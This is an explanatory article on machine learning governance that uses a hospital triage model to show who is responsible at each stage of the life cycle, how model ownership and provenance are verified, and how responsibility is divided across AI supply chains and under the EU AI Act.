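# Principals and their responsibilities across the machine learning life cycle

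## Who are the principals in a machine learning system, and what is each responsible for?

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes partly from data as well as from a programmer's instructions. Building and running one usually takes several parties, and when the system fails, each can plausibly blame another. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia et al., 2021) calls these parties principals. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security.) The paper describes governance as standardising how principals deal with one another, so that society gets the benefits of machine learning at an acceptable risk.

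For example, a hospital might commission a triage model from a contractor to rank emergency patients by urgency. The contractor trains the model on past patient records that the hospital's records office extracts. Nurses enter each new patient's details and read off a score, which affects how long the patient waits. A data protection authority may inspect the arrangement, and an outsider may try to corrupt or copy the model. If the model underrates some patients' urgency, the records may have had gaps, the contractor may have trained the model badly, the hospital may have asked for the wrong thing, or a nurse may have typed the wrong age.

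*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations in a computer system, and "thus the unit of accountability". Its glossary includes an entry for a principal that several people use, as nurses on a ward might share a login. AI companies also use the word for those whose instructions a model should follow, as in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), but those who may instruct a model are not necessarily those responsible for harm.

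### The life cycle and the six roles

Chandrasekaran and colleagues divide a model's life into three stages of two steps each. Data preparation consists of collection and cleaning. Cleaning includes discarding improperly gathered records. Model development consists of training and testing. Deployment consists of serving (running the model at scale on new cases) and retirement, which accounts of the life cycle often omit.

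Each step can go wrong in its own way. Collection can fail because the law restricts it, because it is unclear which data the task needs, or because nobody has a reason to gather them. Training is hard to investigate afterwards because it relies on expert insight or opaque algorithms. Testing measures performance on data held back from training, and typically assumes that those data resemble the training data. A triage model can therefore pass such a test and still do badly on patients unlike those in the records.

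The authors confine themselves to supervised learning, in which the dataset is a list of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$: here, a patient's details and the correct urgency. Training adjusts the model's parameters $w$ over and over by the rule

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's error on a random batch of pairs and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Different parties control different symbols. The records office determines which pairs exist, and the contractor picks $\mathcal{L}$ and $\eta$. The hospital's requirements fix what $y$ stands for, which might be a doctor's judgement at the time or death within a day. Nurses and patients control nothing in the formula. They supply new values of $x$ once training is over.

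The model owner, in this case the hospital, has a task for the model. It states the requirements and specifies who may access the result and how. It wants to benefit from the application, often through profit, but it also has reason to guard privacy, since a leak would damage its reputation and cause trouble with regulators. The model builder is the contractor, who interprets the requirements and designs a solution. Builders want to win the commission. They have most of the technical power because they choose the training method, but they depend on someone else for representative data.

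The data collector gathers data that meets the owner's and builder's requirements, including those for privacy. The collector's power comes from deciding what goes into the dataset. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't attribute any particular motive to the role.

An end user is anyone using a system that contains a model. The role covers people who operate the system, such as a nurse, and people it serves, such as a hospital patient, a company's customer or a citizen asking for government benefits. End users want correct answers, and they want what they submit to stay confidential. Their power lies mostly in choosing what to submit.

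The principals also include adversaries. An adversary is any entity that wishes to disrupt any phase of the life cycle, for instance by inserting corrupted records into the training data (data poisoning) or by altering an input slightly so that the model produces a wrong output (an adversarial example). An end user who queries the model to copy it is also an adversary.

The remaining principal is the trusted arbitrator, or regulator, who audits services for compliance with rules such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and settles disputes between other principals. Regulators seek to limit harm to society, and can set requirements and fine those who fail to meet them. This definition combines the body that writes a standard with the body that enforces it, though in practice these are often separate.

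They do not chart roles against stages, but their descriptions imply roughly the following division.

| Principal | In the hospital | Data preparation | Training and testing | Serving | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The hospital | States requirements | States requirements | Controls access; may deploy | Decides when to retire the model |
| Model builder | The contractor | Says what data the model needs | Designs, trains and tests | May deploy | No set task |
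| Data collector | The records office | Sources the data | No set task | May ask for removal of data | Removals may force retirement |
| End user | Nurses and patients | No set task | No set task | Submits cases, receives scores | Removals may force retirement |
| Adversary | An outside attacker | Poisons the data | Tampers with the training process | Submits deceptive inputs, copies the model | No typical attack |
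| Regulator | The data protection authority | Sets rules on data | Sets limits on privacy loss and unfairness | Audits, settles disputes | May encourage retirement |

One body can hold several roles. The hospital is the owner and, through its records office, also the data collector.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues name no separate principal for serving the model. They leave deployment to the builder or the owner, with no rule for telling which, and elsewhere they mention a "service provider" who publishes the model. This gap matters in practice because serving often runs on different software from training. If the contractor's model scores well in testing but badly once the hospital's IT staff have connected it to the admissions system, each side can argue that the other deployed it, and only their contract can settle the dispute.

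### What the principals owe one another

The framework built on these roles has four parts: identity, accountability, assurance and life-cycle management. Establishing identity means recognising which principals take part in a system and how they interact with it. The framework does this through ownership, defined as the process of associating a principal with the training data, the test data (the new cases that users submit) or the trained model. Ownership in this sense is not always legal property. In most jurisdictions copyright does not protect facts, so the hospital may hold no copyright in a single blood pressure reading. In the paper's reading, Canadian law leans towards giving people access to their personal information rather than ownership of it.

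Identity comes first because, in their view, nobody can hold an entity accountable for a model's failures without proof that the model belongs to it. Ordinary access control, which governs who may open which file, is not enough because machine learning also moves information from data into models, where it is harder to see. A patient's record, for example, can keep affecting scores long after anyone last opened it.

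This argument is most useful when a party denies that a model is its own, or when a stolen copy is in circulation. It is less useful for the hospital, where everyone knows who commissioned the model and who trained it, and the hard part is dividing responsibility among the known parties. Establishing who owns the model does not settle that, because the records office may have spoiled the model with patchy data without owning any part of it.

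Accountability, the second part, means establishing which principals are responsible for the system's failures, through a process called attribution. Any principal may be responsible. A builder who detects that the incoming data have drifted away from what the model needs may hold the collector to account, and the collector may in turn hold whoever contributed the data to account. The paper also suggests that methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data could be used to hold accountable whichever principal submitted them. This is a problem in the hospital example, because a nurse who enters a patient with a rare condition has submitted such an input but has done nothing wrong. The method can identify who submitted the query, but it can't determine whether the collector should have included such patients in the data or whether the owner should have warned the nurse about them.

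Assurance concerns failures that have not happened yet. Chandrasekaran and colleagues follow the security textbook author Matt Bishop in defining trust as the belief that a system is secure, and assurance as the techniques for building confidence from evidence. The owner makes claims to users and regulators, so it needs the evidence. For the data, the evidence is mostly documentation of how the collector worked, since they knew of no formal guarantee that a dataset is clean or representative. For training, it can be a mathematical certificate, such as a proof that small changes to an input will not change the answer. During serving, the hospital would want proof that its scores come from the model the contractor advertised rather than a cheaper substitute, and patients would want their details kept confidential.

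Such evidence can be sound but useless to the person who receives it. Differential privacy, a standard technique for training on sensitive data, guarantees that adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This factor is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\varepsilon = 10$, and a hospital could truthfully advertise either as a guarantee. The paper concedes that the average user cannot easily interpret parameters like $\varepsilon$ or use them to state a requirement.

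Life-cycle management covers what the owner must be able to do after release. If a patient withdraws consent, deleting the record from the hospital's database does not remove its influence on the model. Removing that influence is called machine unlearning. Retraining from scratch without the record gives the strongest guarantee but takes the most computation. Less demanding methods arrange the original training so that only part of it needs repeating, or adjust the parameters towards what they would have been without the record. Some researchers argue that a model with strong differential privacy needs no change because it reveals so little about any individual, but such models are often less accurate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave it to regulators to decide how thorough the removal must be, but suggest that limiting privacy leakage might be enough when a person withdraws data, while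 poisoned data might call for complete retraining.

Repair can also mean fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches the model something new but may make it worse at cases it used to handle. Restoring a backup does not help if the backup's parameters have the same fault. If so many patients withdraw their records that the remaining ones cannot support a usable model, the owner may have to retire the model.

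### Parties without a role

The patients whose old records trained the model are not principals. Chandrasekaran and colleagues represent them through other roles. In one passage a data collector invokes the right to be forgotten, and in another a user revokes access to personal information. Neither role fits the hospital example, because the records office, as data collector, has little reason to press its own employer to delete records, and a former patient who moved away ten years ago is not a user of the triage system.

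The list also omits people whom the system affects but does not serve, such as those at a neighbouring clinic that might fill up with patients the model ranked as less urgent. Everyone on the list is there because of something they do, so it leaves out those who only bear the consequences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, in which 272 experts could see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. The panel judged AI users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies. These opinions concern AI risks in general and settle nothing about a particular hospital, but they suggest that a list of the people who can act is a poor guide to who gets hurt.

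The list's omission of suppliers is the gap that has grown most since 2021. A contractor today may well adapt a base model (a large general model from another company) and run it on rented computers. The base-model company is not the builder, because it never interpreted the hospital's requirements, and it is not the owner, because it has no triage task. The six roles could still apply if the base model were treated as a separate system with its own owner and builder, but they would not describe the connection between the two systems, through which faults can pass.

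*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the connections between actors. Its roles are infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries (who label data or fine-tune and monitor models, for example), user-facing firms, and users and consumers. These roles cover chip makers and cloud companies, as well as individuals, whom an appendix lists among the data providers. There is no role for adversaries or for a model owner in the 2021 sense, and the hospital becomes a user like any other, even though it may have set the requirements. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues place regulators outside the chain because they think regulators still do little to shape it.

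Their hypothetical hospital case shows why the change is useful. A hospital uses one company's model to predict sepsis and another company's model to transcribe doctors' dictation. The transcription company releases an update that is better overall but worse at transcribing a few medical terms spoken with certain accents. The errors enter patient records and make the sepsis scores wrong, so doctors respond more slowly to high-risk patients. The transcription company may not know that the sepsis model exists. It could loosely count as a data collector on the 2021 list, though nobody gave it any requirements for the sepsis model's data.

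*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides the roles more finely, into fifteen across data, models, programs and infrastructure, and separates a model's host from its creator. The hospital and its contractor could at least use that distinction to describe their disagreement.

Two assumptions also keep the 2021 list short. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that the computers underneath the model are secure, so they give the cloud provider no role, and no principal is responsible for a breach there. They also assume a trustworthy regulator, but concede that this may fail, because authoritarian regimes use machine learning too and even an honest regulator may have no legal access to the sensitive data it would need. A more ordinary problem is that the regulator may also be a customer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues,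 2026) traced relationships among about 9,700 organisations from public documents, and it describes public bodies as both buyers and regulators of AI. If the hospital is public, the government that audits the triage model may also have paid for it.

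## Can a model, a dataset or a failure be traced to a principal?

In the 2021 framework, accountability depends on proof of who owns each model. Suppose a rival firm sells a copy of the contractor's triage model under its own name. The rival may have stolen the file, or it may have queried the model many times and trained a second model on the answers (model extraction). Chandrasekaran and colleagues regard extraction as impossible to prevent, because every answer from a model accurate enough to be useful reveals information about that model. The remaining option is to recognise the copy afterwards, and they describe three ways to do so: watermarks, dataset inference and proof-of-learning.

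All three suit an owner who wants to claim a model. But accountability often requires tracing a model that has harmed someone to a firm that would rather disown it and has little reason to volunteer the evidence.

### Watermarks and dataset inference

A watermark is a secret pattern of answers that the builder trains into a model. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which the builder picks some odd inputs that have no correct answer, gives each a random label, and trains the model to return those labels. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the inputs and counts how many of its answers match the labels.

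Suppose the model sorts inputs into ten classes and the owner has eight secret inputs. Adi and colleagues assume that an unrelated model is equally likely to return any label for an input that has no correct answer. Such a model would match one secret label with probability 1/10 and all eight with probability $(1/10)^8 = 10^{-8}$, or one in a hundred million.

This calculation fails if the claimant chose the inputs after seeing the suspect model. Anyone can run a stranger's model on eight inputs and present its answers as secret labels, which will match perfectly but prove nothing. To prevent this, the owner can publish a commitment, which is a string computed from the secret inputs and labels. Nobody can work out the inputs and labels from the string, and the owner cannot later pass off different ones as the originals. If the string has a reliable date from before the suspect model existed,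 the claimant cannot have copied the answers from that model.

However, a date does not make it safe to assume that unrelated models answer at random. Models trained for the same task on similar data tend to share weaknesses, so an input designed to fool one often fools others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that a dishonest accuser can exploit this by committing in advance to inputs that future models will probably get wrong in the same way. They surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked several well-known ones, all successfully. One of their targets was the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service.

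The judge in such a dispute must also decide how many matches are enough, because a thief can alter a stolen model until it loses some of them. Liu and colleagues compare several thresholds. A threshold at the highest score among independently trained models catches most thieves but makes false claims easy. One at the lowest score among known copies makes false claims hard, but a thief can evade it with small changes to the model. Liu and colleagues think an average of the two groups' scores is the most sensible choice in practice.

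Dataset inference tests whether a model learned from a particular dataset, without needing a planted secret. If only one party held that dataset, a positive result links the model to that party. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the method cannot prove ownership when the data are public. In the triage case, the hospital and the contractor both held the patient records, so a positive result for the rival's model would suggest a leak but not show which of them it came from.

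### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using a record of training to show who trained a model. The builder can record how the parameters change throughout training, batch by batch, whereas a thief usually has only the final parameters.

The builder saves the model's parameters every $k$ steps. It also logs which data points went into each batch, a cryptographic signature of those points, and settings such as the step size. It then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. This stops anyone else from presenting the same log as their own.

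The verifier, who might be an expert working for a court, first checks the parameters that training started from. If the builder claims they were random, they should pass a statistical test for the distribution that the builder names. If they came from another model, that model needs its own proof. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen parameters were a random starting point.

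Repeating the whole of training would cost too much, so the verifier picks the largest few jumps between saved points in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues expected a forger who was trying to save work to need unusually large jumps. For each one, the verifier loads the saved parameters $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps with the logged data and settings, and obtains $W'_{t+k}$. The jump passes if

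$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \leq \delta$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of parameters. The threshold $\delta$ cannot normally be zero, because the same calculation on different hardware gives slightly different results. It has to be larger than this noise but well below the distance between two models that someone trains separately with the same recipe.

When one model builds on another, the chance that the whole chain of proofs passes is the product of the chances for each proof. If three honest proofs each pass with probability 0.95, the chain passes with probability about 0.86. A contractor who adapts a base model would also need the base-model company to have kept a log and be willing to share it.

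Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from a finished model takes at least as much computation as training it, but they did not prove this for every way of faking a log. Later that year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced fake logs that passed the check with much less computation than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included several of the method's inventors, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a verifier could block those attacks by choosing stricter settings. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings.

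The new attacks exploited the tolerance $\delta$ and the shortcut of checking only some jumps. Tightening $\delta$ is difficult because nobody has a precise model of how noise affects training, and a threshold that is too tight will reject honest builders. It is also unknown whether a forger who knows the final parameters can construct a plausible training path with little compute. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably robust check requires a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

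Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the weakness was still there two years later. In their alternative, the verifier uses the log to construct artificial data that would have produced the same training path, then trains new models on those data. A genuine log should yield data that train accurate models. The scheme withstood the known attacks in their experiments. But it picks the best of several competing logs, so it suits disputes between people who claim a model better than cases in which nobody wants to claim it.

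A genuine builder can also lie about the data. If a patient's record should never have been in the training set, the builder might claim to have used a different batch in place of the one that contained it, chosen to produce almost the same training step. The inventors of this method, called data forging, argued that the small mismatch would pass for hardware noise. If so, nobody could establish what data a model had learned from. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the noise for several kinds of network. The errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets the threshold close to the measured noise would catch them. This result is more encouraging than that of Fang and colleagues, but it covers a narrower case, in which the saved parameters are real and only the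 batches are false. Suliman and colleagues only conjecture that a perfect forgery is infeasible to find.

### Recognising the descendants of a language model

Fingerprinting compares how two models behave. Many versions need neither a planted secret nor a training log, so it is the most promising approach when the suspected firm will not cooperate. Recent work applies it to large language models.

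Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether one model was derived from another by giving both random fragments of text and counting how often they chose the same next token. Because unrelated models sometimes agree too, the test reports descent only if the suspect model agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with any of a set of control models. In trials on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95% of the descents it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of the real ones. Heavy retraining can hide a model's parent, and unrelated models that learned from similar data can look related.

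*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by looking for inherited variants, as scholars do with manuscripts. The test uses multiple-choice questions on which the source model consistently and confidently picks a wrong option that unrelated models rarely pick. In one illustration with 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of the source chose the same wrong option 39 times, while a separately trained model from the same Qwen family did so 10 times. The method traces the descent of parameters, so two models from one company can count as unrelated. Across 770 pairs of models, it detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. In a second set of 1,260 pairs, which varied how the models were deployed, it detected 93.5% at the same false-positive rate.

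When true cases are rare, a test with a 1% error rate can produce more false matches than true ones. Suppose a regulator finds a fault in a base model and screens 1,010 other models, of which 10 descend from it. At *Stemma*'s first set of rates, the regulator would flag about 9 of the 10 descendants and about 10 of the 1,000 unrelated models, so more than half of the matches would be wrong. The regulator could use these results to decide whom to investigate, but they would be a poor basis for a fine.

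A model may also have several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with a pool of candidates and repeatedly moves the one most similar to the suspect model into a set, until the rest look equally distant from it. Given enough prompts, the set contains every true ancestor with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. The guarantee limits the risk of missing an ancestor. An accused firm worries about its model being wrongly included, and avoiding that error depends on the true ancestors being clearly more similar to the suspect than the other candidates are.

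A dishonest developer can also claim a model that someone else trained independently, and *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that such claims have succeeded against existing fingerprinting methods. One partial solution is to stop claimants from choosing the expected answers. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) have the owner write ten questions and feed them into a hash function, a calculation whose output nobody can steer. The output assigns each question one of 256 stock replies, and the owner trains the model to give them. Two correct replies out of ten establish the claim. Russinovich, Cai and Salem estimate that an unrelated model gives any one reply less than once in 1,000 times, so it would pass about 4.5 times in 100,000.

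That figure applies to one set of questions fixed in advance. A claimant who could query the suspect model first and keep trying new sets would expect to pass by chance after about 22,000 attempts, so a dated commitment to the questions still matters. Dates also settle whose claim comes first. If one firm publishes a model, a second adapts it and a third adapts the second firm's version, the first two may both find their fingerprints in the third model. Russinovich and colleagues would have the first firm show that its fingerprint is in the second firm's model too.

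As of 2026, an outsider who can only send queries can usually tell whether one language model descends from another, as long as nobody has disguised the connection. Nikolić and colleagues mainly tested cases where developers were not trying to evade detection, and *Stemma* makes the same assumption. Firms with something to hide are the most likely to violate this assumption. Proving who trained a model remains an unsolved problem when someone is determined to lie about it.

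### From a failure to its cause

Even a perfect test of a model's descent would not explain why it failed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat methods that detect particular kinds of failure as a first step towards attribution. They name a responsible principal for only some of the seven types below, and the other entries in the third column follow from the principals' roles. The last column describes research as of 2021.

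| Failure | What detectors look for | Whom it might point to | Reliability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | Low confidence, or odd activity inside the model | Whoever submitted the input, or the data collector | Many methods, but an alarm gives no reason for the input |
| Drift | Rising error rates, or a change in incoming data | The data collector or its contributors | Several families of methods; some need to know the correct answers |
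| Poisoning | Outliers in the data, or odd behaviour during training | An adversary, or the collector who accepted the data | Few methods at collection, more during training |
| Adversarial inputs | Statistical differences from ordinary inputs | Whoever submitted the input | Doubtful, since researchers tested few detectors against attackers who adapt |
| Model extraction | Unusual spacing between queries | The user who sent the queries | Fails if the queries resemble normal data |
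| Privacy attacks | No known signal during use | A user, in principle | No method, because the queries can look ordinary |
| Synthetic content | Traces left by the generating model | The owner or user of that model | Detection sometimes works; naming the model is hard |

The attacks that most resemble normal use are the hardest to detect. For example, someone who wants to learn whether a neighbour's record was in the training data can query the triage model with plausible patient records.

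The main objection to this approach is that finding a cause does not settle who is to blame. An "unusual input" alarm could go off because a nurse entered a patient with a rare condition, but also because the nurse mistyped an age, an attacker tampered with the entry, or the records office left out a whole group of common cases. To choose between these explanations, an investigator has to know which patients the hospital asked the model to cover.

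Drift raises the same difficulty. If a large care home opens near the hospital, the hospital's patients will be older and the model's scores will get worse. The contractor could hardly blame the records office, because the records were accurate when the office extracted them. Responsibility depends on who had agreed to monitor the model after release, which a drift detector cannot determine.

Detection still narrows the search for the responsible principal. If the input was ordinary and the data were sound, the fault is more likely to lie in the training or the hospital's requirements. Detection can also provide evidence of intent. One strange query is weak evidence, but thousands of evenly spaced queries from a single account are hard to explain innocently.

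### Audits and logs

Audits are used to find failures that nobody has noticed yet. In ordinary computer security, an audit is a formal examination that reconstructs a chain of events and identifies who took part. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extend the term to checking an owner's claims about a model, such as that it is unbiased. They call an audit internal when the owner carries it out and external when an independent party does.

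An internal auditor can read the code, the parameters and the logs, but an external auditor who can't trust the owner may have to rely on queries alone. If the hospital says it has removed a patient's record from the model, an internal auditor can read the deletion code and check that retraining left the record out. An external auditor has to guess from the model's answers whether the record still influences it, and the available tests raise many false alarms. External auditors are also easier to fool. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite work showing that an owner can evade a fairness audit by substituting a simpler, more presentable model for the real one.

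The auditors with the most access therefore have the most reason to be lenient. But the distinction combines who the auditor works for with what the auditor may see, and one doesn't have to determine the other. If the logs exist, an independent auditor with access to them would avoid much of the problem.

Logs are harder to keep for machine learning than for ordinary software. Training depends on the data, random choices and outside events, so there is far more to record, and each stage of the life cycle needs different information. The logs can also require a lot of storage. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so a proof-of-learning log with 1,000 saved points would need 14 terabytes for the parameters alone. The logs may also contain the patient details that the system is supposed to protect, which are difficult to remove from a continuous stream of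 entries.

An investigator needs more than technical logs. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records a system produces, such as who submitted which case, and records about the system, such as how an organisation commissioned, built and tested it. Records the system produces can identify the nurse who typed the age, but only records about the system can show whether the hospital asked for a model that handles rare conditions.

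Keeping records also changes how people work. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 thought the changes were positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful about documentation. But 23 said employees had resisted or tried to evade record-keeping. One had seen people make "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (performance targets) and reverse them after the audit. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages may not hold for hospitals or large AI companies.

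Dated commitments, like those owners use for watermarks, would help against this sort of tampering. An auditor could see that a record had changed after its date, but not that the first entry was false.

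## Who answers when many organisations build and run one system?

Suppose the contractor licenses a general-purpose language model from a large AI company instead of training the triage model from scratch. It fine-tunes the model on the hospital's records and runs the result on a cloud provider's computers. The contractor is now an integrator, a firm that adapts another firm's model for a particular use. The powers that the 2021 framework gives to a single model owner are now split among several parties, and the hospital, the contractor and the AI company could each truthfully call itself the owner. The hospital has the task and commissions the triage tool. The AI company decides who may license the base model and when to replace it. The contractor may own the fine-tuned parameters, and the cloud provider can cut off access to the whole system.

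### Many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, the person closest to the harm is often not the one who made the decision behind it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes four levels at which the problem arises. No one person in a company makes all the development decisions. Several groups of engineers write different parts of the program and borrow code from outsiders. The program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that can also fail.

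The same problem arises within machine learning itself, because many people have already worked on a pre-trained model by the time the contractor receives it. Its developers designed it for general use, and the contractor applies it to one narrow task. Cooper and colleagues think the AI company may share the blame for a bad result if it never specified what the model was suitable for.

Another of Nissenbaum's barriers, "ownership without liability", poses a problem for a framework that starts from ownership. Software firms have long claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming responsibility in their terms of service for what the products do. An injured patient could not overcome such a clause by proving that the AI company owns the base model.

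*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) moved the discussion from many hands in one organisation to many organisations that exchange data and services. No common manager can order these organisations to cooperate, and each can see only part of the chain. The paper calls the limit of what each can see the accountability horizon. The hospital knows its contractor and perhaps the name of the base model, but probably not who labelled the data used to train it.

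Engineers' own ideas about their job make this worse. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and academia about guidelines for responsible AI. Many of them thought the questions in the guidelines were not theirs to answer. They took responsibility for their own module and left the rest to whoever came before or after them in the chain. This explains how conscientious people can leave some responsibilities unclaimed, though the interviews can't show how often that leads to harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* uses the phrase "nobody's fault" environment for the combined result in chains with few shared standards and poor records.

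### What passes down the chain

The contractor might hope to rely on safeguards that the AI company has already built in. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, examined whether such properties survive, using fairness as the example. They trained base models to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{error} + \alpha \cdot \text{unfairness}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes fairness count for more. They then fine-tuned each model on new data with a fairness penalty of its own, as a downstream firm might. The models sorted photographs into land birds and water birds. The background of each photograph stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race, because water birds appear more often against water and a model can learn to rely on that.

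Their mathematical analysis shows that a downstream firm can undo the upstream fairness constraint. But across more than 10,000 trained models, the downstream model lost more accuracy for the same degree of fairness when the upstream penalty was stronger. The upstream choice affected this trade-off more than the downstream firm's choice did. In the hospital's case, the AI company could not promise that a property it had trained into the base model would survive the contractor's work, and the contractor inherited the effects of the company's training choices. The experiments used small image classifiers and retrained only the final layer, so a contractor who retrains more of a model may have more freedom.

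Explanations also get worse as they travel. Suppose a patient asks why the tool gave a low score. The contractor can explain its own component, but for the base model it has to rely on the AI company's explanation. Hopkins and colleagues studied explanations that approximate a model's behaviour near one case with a simple linear rule. For a chain of $d$ firms, they proved a limit on the expected squared error $e_1$ of the last firm's explanation:

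$$e_1 \leq C^{d-1} e_d + C'\,(1 + C + \dots + C^{d-2})$$

Here $e_d$ is the error in the first supplier's explanation, and $C$ and $C'$ are constants. If $C = 2$ and there are four firms, the first supplier's error can grow eightfold, and the other firms add errors of their own. In simulations, people seeking a different decision had to change more if they followed a supply-chain explanation than if they followed a direct one.

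A hospital that wants to identify its indirect suppliers will find only some of them in public sources. Cen and colleagues mapped the AI supply chain by starting with 36 developers of large models and searching month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. When they checked 50 of these relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail they examined, and four of the other five had sources they could no longer check. The map can reveal indirect dependencies. For example, it records that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service.

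It is much better at showing that a connection exists than at showing what the parties agreed. Public documents omit private deals, and the search missed many paywalled pages and most sources in other languages. Coverage is densest around the large developers. About 80% of the relationships appear in only one document in a given month, so missing a single article can mean missing a supplier. A regional contractor's agreement with one hospital would probably not appear, nor would its clause on who must monitor the model.

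### Sharing responsibility or placing it on one party

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm, because nobody in the chain has all the relevant information. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. Integrators adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically capable. Users understand the setting best but may never hear of a fault that a supplier found. Some risks arise only when the components interact, so no single firm could have seen them in its own product.

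Suppose the base model misreads some abbreviations in nurses' notes and therefore underrates certain patients. The AI company saw this in its own tests and told nobody. The contractor never checked for it. The hospital noticed odd scores but kept using the tool. The AI company can be held responsible because it contributed to the problem and knew about it. The contractor can be held responsible because it had control over the choice of model and fine-tuning data. The hospital had the last chance to prevent harm.

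An investigator can use the test to decide what to ask about each party, but it gives no weights for cases like this one, where the answers conflict. The knowledge criterion is also weak because a firm that avoids testing its product will know less about its faults, so the law would have to cover what the firm should have known as well. Reed and colleagues do hold that the regulated user, such as a bank or a hospital, always remains primarily responsible. Microsoft, a large supplier of AI models and cloud services, funded their research.

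When responsibility is shared, an injured patient may have to prove what happened inside several companies, some of them abroad. This is the main argument for naming one party whom victims can find and sue. Cooper and colleagues note that the accountable party need not be the one directly at fault. Law or policy may choose a party because of its ability to pay damages, its ability to explain what happened or its position in an organisation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* gives an example from the United States, where the communications regulator could identify Lingo Telecom as the carrier of AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice, and fined it $1 million for transmitting them.

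Reed and colleagues object that a single responsible party would answer for things outside its knowledge and control. This objection is serious if the party is a small contractor that one large claim could bankrupt. The two positions are partly compatible, however, because the law can let the patient claim everything from one firm and let that firm then recover shares from its suppliers. The four criteria would govern this second dispute, between companies that have lawyers and contracts, and the patient would not have to wait for the outcome. Economists use game theory to study whether such rules also change how carefully each firm behaves.

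### The AI Act's answer

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, puts most duties for a high-risk system on one provider and requires others to help it. The provider develops the system or has it developed, then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. The 2021 principals fit these roles roughly as follows.

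| Principal | In the hospital | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The hospital | Deployer, or provider if it puts the tool into service under its own name |
| Model builder | The contractor | Provider if it supplies the tool under its own name, otherwise a supplier |
| Owner and builder of the base model | The AI company | Provider of a general-purpose model, and supplier to the triage system |
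| Data collector | The records office | No separate role; the provider answers for the quality of training data |
| End user | Nurses and patients | Nurses act under the deployer's authority; patients have no duties |
| Adversary | An outside attacker | No role; the provider must protect the system against attacks |
| Regulator | Public authorities | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models |

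Responsibility under the Act therefore depends on whose name is on the system, whereas the 2021 framework assigns it to whoever has the task. A hospital that commissions a triage tool and runs it under its own name may be the provider even if it wrote none of the code.

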